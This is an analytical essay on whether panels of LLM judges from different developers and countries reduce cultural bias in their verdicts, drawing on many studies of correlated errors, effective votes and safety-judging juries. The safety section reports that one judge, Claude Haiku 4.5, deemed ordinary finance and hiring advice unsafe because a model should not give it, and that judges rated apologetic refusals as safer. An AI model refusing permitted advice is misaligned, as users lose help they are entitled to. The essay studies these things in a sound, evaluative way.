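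The human rater found the Farsi answers worse for all three chatbots, but the guardrail FlowJudge scored them higher than the English ones for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A team that relied on FlowJudge would have concluded, contrary to the human rater, that those two chatbots were safer in Farsi. Another guardrail, Glider, was stricter than the human rater throughout and scored the Farsi answers lower than the English ones under the same policy.

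Translating only the policy also changed the verdicts. Glider's score for the same answer moved by at least two points on its five-point scale in 36 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the chatbot. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider only once, so some of these changes may be random. GPT-5-nano, which could only pass or fail an answer, changed its verdict in 10 to 21 percent of cases. FlowJudge's scores moved by two points or more in at most 3 percent of cases, but it gave high scores to almost everything, so its consistency is not good evidence that it judged the Farsi answers well.

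## How much could a mixed jury dilute one model's bias in theory?

If one judge leans towards the standards of a particular culture, judges from elsewhere might offset its bias. How much they can offset it depends on what the judges have in common.

### The parts of a judge's lean

Take a fixed set of items, such as pictures of food, and a stated reference pool of human raters. A judge's lean is its average score minus the pool's average score. For judge j, the lean splits into

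b_j = s + g_j + u_j

where b_j is the lean, s is the part that all models share, g_j is the part that models of the same developer origin share, and u_j is the judge's own part. To make the split unique, let the origin parts add up to zero across the origins, and the own parts average zero over all the models of an origin.

If a jury averages its judges' scores, its lean is

s + average of the g_j + average of the u_j

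Adding models to a jury reduces the effect of the biases specific to each model. If these biases are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, their average has a standard deviation of 0.15 points in a jury of four and 0.1 in a jury of nine. Bias that all the models share is not reduced, because every score contains all of it.

Adding judges from the same origin doesn't reduce the origin part of the bias either, since they all have the same one. Equal numbers of judges from two origins cancel it completely, but this removes less bias than it seems to, because any lean the two origins have in common is already counted in the shared part. It is more useful to check whether the two origins' total leans fall on opposite sides of the reference pool.

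### Two mixed juries

Suppose a judge scores items 0.8 points higher than the reference pool, and a developer adds judges from a second origin until the numbers are equal. Ignoring the own parts, the result could be either of these:

| | Large shared part | Small shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Origin parts | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.7 and −0.7 |
| Lean of the first origin | 0.8 | 0.8 |
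| Lean of the second origin | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Lean of the mixed jury | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The original judge has the same lean in both columns, so the developer could not learn from testing it alone whether a mixed jury is worth having. When the shared part is large, mixing removes only a quarter of the lean, and using only judges of the second origin would be better (0.4). When the shared part is small, mixing removes seven eighths of the lean, and the jury does much better than judges of either origin alone.

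Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two people's estimates bracket the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. They show that if bracketing ever happens, averaging must be more accurate than the average judge. Without bracketing, the size of the average's error equals the average size of the errors, as in the table, where 0.6 is halfway between 0.8 and 0.4.

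An unequal mix of judges sometimes works better than an equal one. With the small shared part, three judges of the first origin and four of the second would cancel the lean entirely, since 3 × 0.8 = 4 × 0.6. With the large shared part, no combination brings the lean below 0.4. But a developer needs human ratings to find the right proportions, and could use those same ratings to subtract the lean from a single judge's scores instead.

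The American and Chinese models that Lee and colleagues tested look more like the left-hand column. Their errors in estimating American raters' scores for Chinese pictures were 1.74 and 1.92 points. If the models always overestimated, as the fact that they rarely gave low scores roughly suggests, these errors imply a shared part of about 1.83 points and origin parts of only 0.09 in either direction.

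The choice of reference pool affects only the shared part. If a second pool scores the same items one point higher than the first, every lean falls by one point. The jury's lean drops from 0.1 to −0.9, while the original judge's lean measured against the second pool is only −0.2. Adding the second origin can therefore make the verdict almost neutral by one culture's standards while moving it further from another's.

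A jury's bias can also vary with the kind of content it judges. If a jury scores Chinese dishes a point too high and an equal number of American dishes a point too low, its average bias is zero, even though it is wrong about both. The calculation is therefore informative only when done separately for each kind of content.

### Why the judges cannot reveal what they share

Without human ratings, a judge can only be compared with other judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measures each judge's offset from the average of the whole jury. These offsets add up to zero by definition, and they don't show any lean that all the judges share, because that lean is part of the average.

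Their method is a way to cancel the offsets using only one judge per answer. The judges take turns, so all of them score equally often. In a test with five judges and five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full jury about the best model in 51 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent when the judges took turns. The test treated the full jury's ranking as correct, so it could not detect a bias shared by all five judges. Taking turns suits a leaderboard better than a classroom, because a student whose essay goes to one judge is fully exposed to that judge's bias.

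Other methods try to find shared errors in the pattern of scores. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. By default, it treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality. That is reasonable if quality accounts for most of the judges' agreement, but if all the judges reward the same culture's way of writing, the method could treat that preference as part of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the default may fail.

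A simulation in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) suggests that such ratings can help substantially. It gave 20 artificial judges the same bias, then used 100 or 400 human labels to learn how their scores related to human judgement. This worked even when the judges' preferences were the reverse of the human ones. The error grew noticeably only when the judges were near-copies of each other and also measured something largely different from what people cared about. In the worst case with 400 labels, the error was about twice that of a panel of independent judges. Human ratings can therefore correct a bias that adding more models would not remove, but they correct it towards the views of the people who supplied them.

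### Effective votes

Judges also make errors on individual items, and these cancel poorly if the judges make them on the same items. Suppose that each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and that the mean correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of the jury's average error is

(σ² / k) × [1 + (k − 1) × r]

This is the sum of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances that average rσ², divided by k². For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of effective votes:

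effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. The denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.128, so the nine judges give 9 / 4.128, or 2.18, effective votes. Five such judges would give 1.95, and a hundred would give 2.52. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for information sources in general.

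If the judges' errors are equally variable, the formula gives the exact variance of their average, even when some pairs are more correlated than others. The limit requires the stronger assumption that new judges will be as correlated with the jury as the existing ones are. A developer who found unusually independent judges could do better than the limit.

Suppose a jury has eight judge models whose errors correlate at 0.5 within a country and 0.3 between countries. Eight judges from one country are equivalent to 1.78 independent votes, while four from each of two countries are equivalent to 2.16. If errors were uncorrelated between countries, the mixed jury would be equivalent to 3.2. The larger the gap between the two correlations, the more mixing helps, so it would help little if models from different countries made nearly the same mistakes.

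The number of effective votes reflects how correlated the judges' errors are, so it does not detect a bias that all the judges share. Adding 0.6 to every score a judge gives does not change its correlations with the others. Nine judges could have uncorrelated errors, and so count as nine effective votes, while the jury as a whole rated everything 0.6 points too high. A bias that affects some items more than others can raise the correlation, but so can a set of difficult questions, and the number of effective votes does not distinguish between them.

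A jury's total error therefore has two components. One is the square of the jury's average displacement from the human answers, and the other is the variation that remains after averaging, which shrinks towards a floor as judges are added. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) separates these components for judges that choose between labels. Suppose that nine judges share a lean of 0.6 points, and that their errors vary around that lean with a standard deviation of one point and a mean correlation of 0.391. The mean squared error of their average is 0.36 + 1/2.18, or 0.82, compared with 1.36 for one judge. An unlimited number of similar judges would reduce it only to 0.75, and almost half of that would come from the lean.

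Real judges appear to have a ceiling of this kind. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) used results from five judges built in the United States, China and France to estimate how well an unlimited number would perform together. On two subjective criteria for answers in Indian languages, they estimated that the judges' average would still match human raters slightly less well than another human does.

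### Condorcet's jury theorem

The intuition that more judges are better has a famous mathematical basis. In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the conditions as follows:

- One option is correct, whatever the group decides.
- Each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is greater than one half.
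- Whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. With p = 0.7, a majority of three is right with probability 0.784, the sum of the probabilities that all three choose correctly (0.343) and that exactly two do (0.441). A majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time. The effect reverses when p is below one half. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of nine only 27 percent.

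Models can violate the independence condition without seeing each other's votes, because any common cause of those votes is enough. The encyclopedia's examples for human voters include shared evidence, a shared language and shared concepts. Models that learn from much of the same web text share all three.

One possible repair is to assume only that votes are independent given their common causes. For example, two models' mistakes about Bangladesh may be independent given what their shared training text says about the country. But if that text is misleading, each model will probably be wrong, which violates the condition on p. Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that this conflict is general, because once the circumstances are specified in enough detail to make the votes independent, voters will do worse than chance in some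 of them.

A weaker theorem still holds if voters do well more often than they do correspondingly badly. Larger groups are then still better, but their accuracy does not approach certainty. Suppose that shared text is accurate for three quarters of questions, on which each judge is right 80 percent of the time, and misleading for the rest, on which each is right 20 percent of the time. One judge is right on 65 percent of all questions and a jury of nine on 74 percent. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches 75 percent, the share of questions for which the text is accurate.

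The jury of nine is more accurate overall, but on the misleading questions it is right only 2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one judge. If those questions are mostly about one country, a larger jury serves users there worse than one judge would.

### When no answer is correct

Condorcet's first condition, that the question has a correct answer, is the hardest to meet when the subject is culture. A jury can be right or wrong about Spain's emergency number, but there may be no correct answer to whether a boxed lunch from a convenience store would make a good dinner. According to the encyclopedia, judgements of taste may fall outside jury theorems for this reason.

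Suppose that American raters call the lunch bad, Chinese raters call it good, and each juror independently has an 80 percent chance of calling it good. Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority of a large jury will almost certainly call it good. That verdict is right by the Chinese raters' standard (p = 0.8) and wrong by the American raters' standard (p = 0.2). The theorem doesn't determine which standard to use.

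Averaging has a similar problem, because the average of many independent estimates approaches the truth only if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. If the shared part of the judges' bias is 0.6, their average approaches a point 0.6 away from the reference pool's score. That score is itself the truth only if someone has chosen to define it that way.

The theorem can still apply to questions about norms if the norm exists before the jury votes. A survey could answer "Would most adults in Guangzhou be happy to eat this for dinner?", even though it may not be able to answer "Is this a good dinner?" Rewriting the question this way makes the jury's accuracy testable. Somebody must also choose Guangzhou, however, and a vote among models does not justify that choice.

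### Majority, mean or distribution

When cultures disagree, the rule for combining scores can matter as much as the choice of jurors. Suppose every juror of one origin rates an item 2 out of 5 and every juror of another origin rates it 4.

| Jury | Majority vote | Mean | Reported distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four give 2, three give 4 | 2 | 2.86 | 57% for 2, 43% for 4 |
| Three give 2, three give 4 | Tie | 3 | 50% for 2, 50% for 4 |
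| Three give 2, four give 4 | 4 | 3.14 | 43% for 2, 57% for 4 |

Under majority vote, four jurors of one origin outvote three of the other, and the minority's scores have no effect on the verdict. Replacing one of the four with a juror of the other origin then moves the verdict by two points, even if the remaining jurors score the item as before. The median, or middle score, behaves the same way here, because it protects a jury against one eccentric member but not against a bloc. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of composition in practice by comparing juries drawn from four model families, two American and two Chinese, with a jury that balanced the families. The jury's composition changed the outcome of 18.5 percent of comparisons between answers.

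The mean is less sensitive, since replacing one juror moves it by only 0.29 points. But the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, a rating that neither culture gave. A 3 has some merit as a compromise because it is one point from each side, whereas a majority verdict matches one side and is two points from the other. It is misleading as a description, though, because readers will take it to mean that the item is mediocre, when some jurors thought it poor and others thought it good. Seven jurors who all found the item mediocre would produce the same mean.

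A reported distribution keeps the disagreement visible, especially if it shows each origin's scores separately. But the percentages describe only the jurors, not any population. Four jurors from one origin and three from another produce a 57 to 43 split whatever the two countries' sizes. A jury can also understate disagreement within a culture. Li and colleagues give the example of an item that 60 percent of people label one way, 30 percent another and 10 percent a third. If every judge picks the most common label, the majority verdict is right, but the reported distribution is 100 percent for that label.

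A distribution also doesn't settle whether a platform should remove a post or leave it up. If a jury splits four to three along lines of origin, the platform has no neutral way to choose. If removal requires a simple majority, the larger bloc decides. If removal requires a majority within each origin, the post stays up, and if a majority within either origin is enough, the post comes down.

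## Do juries of models from different developers work in practice?

Much of the interest in juries comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced one large judge with a panel of smaller models from several developers. According to Kohli, such panels outperformed large single judges on six datasets, and Li and colleagues say they can also reduce costs. Jurors from other developers can also outvote a judge that prefers answers from its own developer's models.

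A jury can bring these benefits even if its members make many of the same mistakes. But the more of them they share, the less each extra juror adds, and several studies since 2025 have found that jurors share a great many mistakes.

### Nine judges and the best of them

Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, four American, two Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek) and one French (Mistral). In the main task, a judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. For example, "A man is carrying a guitar" leaves open whether he is a musician. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from their most common label.

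| Task | Jury of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes of nine models | Effective votes of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 | 4.03 |
| Choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 | not estimated |

If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 94 percent of the first set instead of 72 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped, even when Kohli used the correct labels to give better judges more weight.

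Verga and colleagues can still be right, because the two studies compared juries with different judges. A panel of small models may beat one large judge and still lose to its own best member. Kohli's jury did beat its average member on the first set, where the nine judges' published error rates imply an average accuracy of 67.5 percent, 4.5 points below the jury's. The best member is also hard to identify in advance. It was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, and finding that out required human labels. A developer without such labels may reasonably use a jury to guard against a poor choice of judge, but one who has them may do better to find the best judge and use it alone.

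People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. The human figures in the table are for ten people, which gives them a slight advantage over the nine models. By the same formula, nine people would have about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 effective votes on the first three tasks, still between 1.6 and 2.5 times as many as the models. These estimates assume that the people are picked at random from a large pool. Ten people with the same background might share more mistakes.

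Neither developer nor country explains much of the overlap in models' errors. On the first set, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and the French Mistral Large 3 with the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). Removing either Mistral or DeepSeek from the jury slightly raised the number of effective votes, while removing Meta's Llama 4 Scout lowered it the most. At least two of the three judges from outside the United States therefore added no independence on this task.

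Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set, and were wrong on 9 percent of those. Asking them to reason before answering slightly reduced the number of effective votes, from 2.18 to 1.94.

### Thirty-two judges and two substitutions

Li and colleagues repeated the three sentence tasks with a much larger and newer jury of 32 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Four American developers made 14 of the models, and six Chinese developers made the other 18. The jury had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, about the same as Kohli's nine judges. On a fourth task, deciding whether online comments were toxic, a slightly different set of 32 models had only 1.68.

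Counting errors against the most common label may be unfair to a jury, because people disagree about many items. Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. On the sentence tasks, the 32 judges matched the human split about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels would have. On toxic comments, the task closest to content moderation, their match was equivalent to that of about one and a half human labels.

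The choice of jurors mattered more than their number. A weaker model can improve a jury if it makes different mistakes from the others. For each of the four tasks, Li and colleagues started with juries of the five and the seven most accurate models, then looked for better juries that differed by at most two members. In all eight cases they found one that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and 25 to 56 percent more diverse, as measured by how differently the jurors' answers depart from the human ones. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. For example, in a jury of five for the second set of sentence pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked 30th and 32nd, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, ranked first and fourth.

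These results give little support to choosing jurors by country. In that example, the jury had two American and three Chinese members both before and after the change. The published lists of jurors show that the national mix stayed the same in four of the eight cases and became more even in the other four. The gains in diversity were mostly larger where the mix stayed the same (42 to 56 percent) than where it became more even (25 to 44 percent). Choosing by developer also added little diversity, since juries of nine models from nine different developers were at most 2.4 percent more diverse than random juries of nine.

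The gains from substitution may be smaller in practice, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the juries on the same items. Their search also required human labels, so it doesn't help someone who wants a jury because they lack those labels.

### Shared mistakes and repeated votes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if each had picked one of the three wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

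Comparing models with random guessing reveals little, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people as well. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for anyone assembling a jury, who will want accurate jurors. Models from different companies may not even be different models. One from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

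Their third test was closer to the work that judges do. Twenty models from five companies rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. With that correlation, a jury of any size would have at most about 1.5 effective votes. The true number may be higher, because Kim and colleagues supplied the human ratings themselves, and any quirk in those ratings would look like an error that all the models shared. A study of culture could have the same problem if its human raters came from one country and had unusual tastes, because models that differed from them in the same way would seem to share a mistake.

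A cheaper kind of jury is one model asked the same question several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on pairs of answers. With a small Qwen model, one vote was right 46.3 percent of the time and a majority of five 48.2 percent. This example proves little, because the judge was right less than half the time, so a majority of five independent votes would have been right only about 43 percent of the time. The results across the repeated-vote juries are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the jury's actual accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation typically missed by less than one.

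Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. However, all the judges came from Chinese developers, so the study did not test juries of models from different countries.

### Juries that judge safety

Models that judge safety can react to wording that has nothing to do with harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judges two copies of the same answer, one of which opened with an apology for being unable to respond. The right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo called the apologetic copy safer more often than the plain one, by 97 percentage points. Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, favored the plain copy by 49 points.

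They then formed three juries. The best consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they picked partly because some of the models' biases opposed each other. For example, Llama tended to favour the first answer and Claude the second. This jury was much less sensitive to superficial features than single judges, and all three juries agreed with human raters about as well as the best single judges did.

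Apologies and the order of the answers still affected the best jury's verdicts. Judging alone, Claude and Llama favoured apologies by 46 and 66 points, while Command R Plus was almost neutral. Apologies may have swayed the jury because Claude and Llama could together outvote Command R Plus. Jurors whose biases cancel on one feature may share a bias on another, so a jury that is balanced on Chinese politics could still be biased on food or family life.

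Some juries have the opposite problem, because their members disagree about what the question means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges from North American developers assess a chatbot's answers in six languages. Some answers gave advice or made decisions in fields such as finance and hiring, while others responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges agreed fairly well in English on whether the answers about violence and crime were safe (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60), but alpha was about zero in every language on whether the advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all, and most of the other judges disagreed. A majority vote would discard Haiku's objection, although it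 is defensible.

Agreement was also poor on whether an answer was culturally sensitive. For the answers about violence and crime, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.03, depending on the language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations and found that even this one judge used the term inconsistently. Sometimes it checked only whether the answer mentioned the user's culture, and sometimes whether the answer contained a stereotype. Averaging the jurors' scores cancels independent errors when the jurors are all estimating the same thing. It doesn't fix disagreement that comes from different readings of the term, because an average of answers to different questions has no clear meaning.

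Juries that did mix origins gave uneven results. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested all 20 possible juries of three drawn from six small judges, three of them American, two Chinese and one French. It compared them with a jury made of three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The juries flagged harmful answers from five other models. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the jury flagged. The figures for mixed juries are medians.

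| Model that wrote the answers | Precision, mixed | Precision, Llama only | Recall, mixed | Recall, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 52.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% | 23.6% | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 21.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% | 32.8% | 49.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 36.6% |

The mixed juries raised fewer false alarms about the GLM models but missed more harmful answers. The reverse was true for the Qwen models. For phi-4, the mixed juries were slightly worse on both measures. The only unmixed jury consisted of Llama models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mixing from the strengths and weaknesses of Llama.

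"Harmful" here means judged harmful by a large Qwen model, which Chen and colleagues used in place of human raters. They checked 100 of its verdicts against another language model's, and the two models agreed on 99. If the jurors from other developers had a different but reasonable idea of harm, their disagreements with the Qwen model would count as errors.

### One model playing several cultures

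A single model can also play a jury of people from different cultures. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had one model play five characters: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer from Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each character answered a question about everyday life, read the other four answers, and revised its own to bring out what they had in common. The model then merged the five answers into one. In one example, ordinary answers named dishes such as hotpot or roast chicken, while the merged answer included mansaf, from Jordan, and ugali, from East Africa.

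Eight models then judged whether each answer leaned towards a particular culture. With GPT-4o playing all the parts in English, they called an average of 57.6 percent of answers unbiased, up from 47.6 percent without the debate. The roles seem to have mattered more than the repeated calls to the model. In a separate check with one judge, the full debate scored 80 percent, while a debate between five characters with no cultural identity scored 59 percent.

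However, no humans rated the answers, and the eight judges differed greatly. The table shows how often each judge called GPT-4o's ordinary English answers unbiased.

| Judge | Developer's country | Answers called unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | China | 99% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 73% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 60% |
| Qwen-32B | China | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 30% |
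| Mistral | France | 17% |
| Llama 70B | United States | 10% |

The American and Chinese judges don't form separate groups, so a national quota would not determine how strict a jury was. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama 70B would change the verdicts more than replacing it with any of the Chinese models. The judges also disagreed about whether the debate had worked. Qwen-32B's figure rose from 51 to 77 percent and Llama's from 10 to 11, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 30 to 21.

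Tan and colleagues responded to this disagreement with another jury, in which judges playing members of different cultures voted on each answer. The share of answers the jury judged unbiased rose from 69 to 86 percent. These figures are probably too high, because a tie between "no bias" and a particular bias counted as "no bias".

Giving one model roles from several cultures and using models from several developers solve different problems. The roles tell a model whose standards to apply, but they all draw on the same knowledge and stereotypes. If the model has a mistaken idea of Kenyan customs, it will repeat the mistake when it plays a health worker in Nairobi. Models from different developers may have different knowledge gaps, but they may all fall back on similar standards if the prompt does not specify whose to use. A jury could combine the two methods by giving each role to models from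 several developers.

### Would a mixed jury correct a cultural lean?

Most of these experiments used tasks with little cultural content, such as sentence pairs, exam questions and instruction following. None compared American, Chinese and mixed juries with human raters from more than one culture. Models that make the same errors on sentence pairs might share fewer errors on questions about wedding customs or table manners, so the figure of about two effective votes may not hold for cultural questions.

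The closest evidence comes from VOIR DIRE, Lee and colleagues' picture benchmark, although it tested its three American and three Chinese models only as separate judges. On Chinese pictures, both groups of models leaned towards the Chinese raters, so a jury of all six would probably lean the same way. The American models matched the American raters slightly better than the Chinese models did, so a developer who wanted to match American raters would probably do slightly better with the American models alone.

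Assigning judges different roles looks only slightly more promising than choosing judges from different developers. When told to answer as an American, only Llama 4 Scout moved to the American side on these pictures, and the other five judges would outvote it.

Politics is a better candidate for a mixed jury, because models' political leanings seem to differ by origin, as in Buyl and colleagues' comparison of how models describe Hong Kong's opposition politicians. If the raters in a reference pool fell between the American and Chinese models, averaging the models' scores would remove part of each side's lean.

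## How should cultural bias in model verdicts be measured?

Researchers need a way to measure cultural bias before they can test whether a mixed jury corrects it. They have to decide whose judgement counts as correct, rule out other causes of a judge's errors, and choose items and raters that represent more than a narrow group. They also have to separate the effect of a developer's country from the effects of a model's language, data and ability.

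### Whose judgement is the standard?

Suppose that two pools of raters and one judge score four dishes from 1 to 5. The ratings here are invented.

| Dish | Pool A | Pool B | Average of both pools | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed lunch | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Cold noodles | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Meat loaf | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rice pudding | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The judge's scores differ from each pool's by one point on average. Its score for the boxed lunch is two points too high for pool A and two points too low for pool B. A researcher who used the pooled average as the standard would report no error, because the judge matches that average exactly.

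The mix of raters also affects which judge looks best. If the researcher recruits four raters from A for every one from B, a judge that copies A's scores has an average error of 0.4, while one that copies B's has an average error of 1.6.

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool of raters separately. This reveals errors in opposite directions, but someone still has to decide which pool the judge should match. That choice is easy for a restaurant app in Guangzhou but hard for a leaderboard with users all over the world.

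An average or majority can also hide disagreement within a single country. *Whose Norms?* asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about conflicts between custom and personal preference. On questions about what people would do themselves, a Qwen model often picked the more popular option but was among the worst models at matching the share of people who chose it. The models were also poor at recognising which situations divided people. The best correlation was 0.24.

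### Lean, leniency, language or knowledge?

A model may score a Bengali essay wrongly because it is biased towards another culture's standards. It may also give every essay a high score, process Bengali poorly, or lack information about the custom the essay describes. A test for cultural bias needs a separate control for each explanation.

| Other explanation | Control | Result that points to a cultural lean |
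|---|---|---|
| General leniency | Items that every pool rates as poor | The judge gives these low scores but still overrates disputed items from one culture |
| Poor language skill | The same item in a careful translation, and items with errors unrelated to culture, such as wrong sums | The judge catches the wrong sums in both languages and misjudges the custom in both |
| Missing knowledge | A separate question about the custom | The judge describes the custom correctly and still marks it down |

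The leniency control needs many bad items. Lee and colleagues' picture benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 227 pictures that both pools rated highly but only 39 that both rated poorly.

Judges also differ in leniency for reasons that have little to do with country. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), seven models scored the same 100 answers to children's questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strictest. On average, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers 0.08 points higher than DeepSeek did, Qwen3.6 0.30 points higher, and Meta's Llama 3.3 0.47 points higher, which places Qwen, a Chinese model, between two American ones.

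Researchers can correct for differences in how generously judges score by subtracting each judge's average error on items that all the rater pools rate alike. This does not help with a judge that never uses the bottom of the scale. It is better to have that judge choose between two items, because a bonus that applies equally to both cannot change the choice.

Testing a judge only in English removes most differences in language skill, but it misses standards that change with the language. Waight and colleagues found such a change when they asked models about the Chinese government in Chinese and English.

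Explaining a custom in the prompt can test whether a judge model lacks knowledge of it, but the explanation may also indicate whose standards to apply. A second prompt should therefore name the country without explaining the custom. If naming Indonesia is enough to make the judge approve of a host who sets a present aside unopened, its disapproval when no country was named probably came from applying a different standard, not from missing knowledge.

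### How rarely researchers check judges outside English

These controls depend on human ratings in the language concerned, which many studies lack. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (July 2026) searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found 650 papers that mentioned language models and judging. Only 49 also used a word such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" (having little training data). The researchers read those 49 and found that 33 used a model to evaluate texts.

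Even among these 33 papers, only 19 included a low-resource language, and in only eight were at least half of the tested languages low-resource. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The comparison of 33 with 650 somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because a third of the 49 papers were irrelevant and the other 601, which nobody read, probably include many false matches too. The search could also miss a paper whose abstract mentioned Hindi but none of the search words.

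The survey's findings on how researchers check their judges are more worrying. Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but not always in the languages where this was most needed. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no comparison, and three of those judged texts in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o alone to evaluate Nepali and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

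Only one of the 33 papers combined several judges' verdicts into one, so there is little research on juries in the languages where a single judge is least reliable.

### Choosing the items

Researchers often choose items because two cultures disagree about them. This makes a difference easier to detect, but the results are then weak evidence about ordinary use. In VOIR DIRE, the American and Chinese pools' scores had a slightly negative correlation over the whole set, but a correlation between 0.04 and 0.39 within single groups of pictures, such as Chinese food. The negative overall correlation came from differences between the groups, mainly each pool's preference for pictures from its own culture. A benchmark made only of Chinese dishes would have suggested slight agreement about which dishes were better.

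It is better to draw most test items at random from the work the judge will do, and to report results for any added disputed items separately. For items about customs, researchers could start with the survey of 90 societies in Eriksson's *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Over the previous twenty years, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Human ratings therefore go out of date, and a judge whose verdicts match current norms could seem biased when compared with old ratings.

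### Countries contain many cultures

VOIR DIRE's raters, five from each country, knew both cultures well and may not share the tastes of neighbours who know only one.

Ratings from people outside a culture may make it look more uniform than it is. *Whose Norms?* found that people agreed with each other least about situations set in their own country, and suggests that this is because people see more variety in groups they know well.

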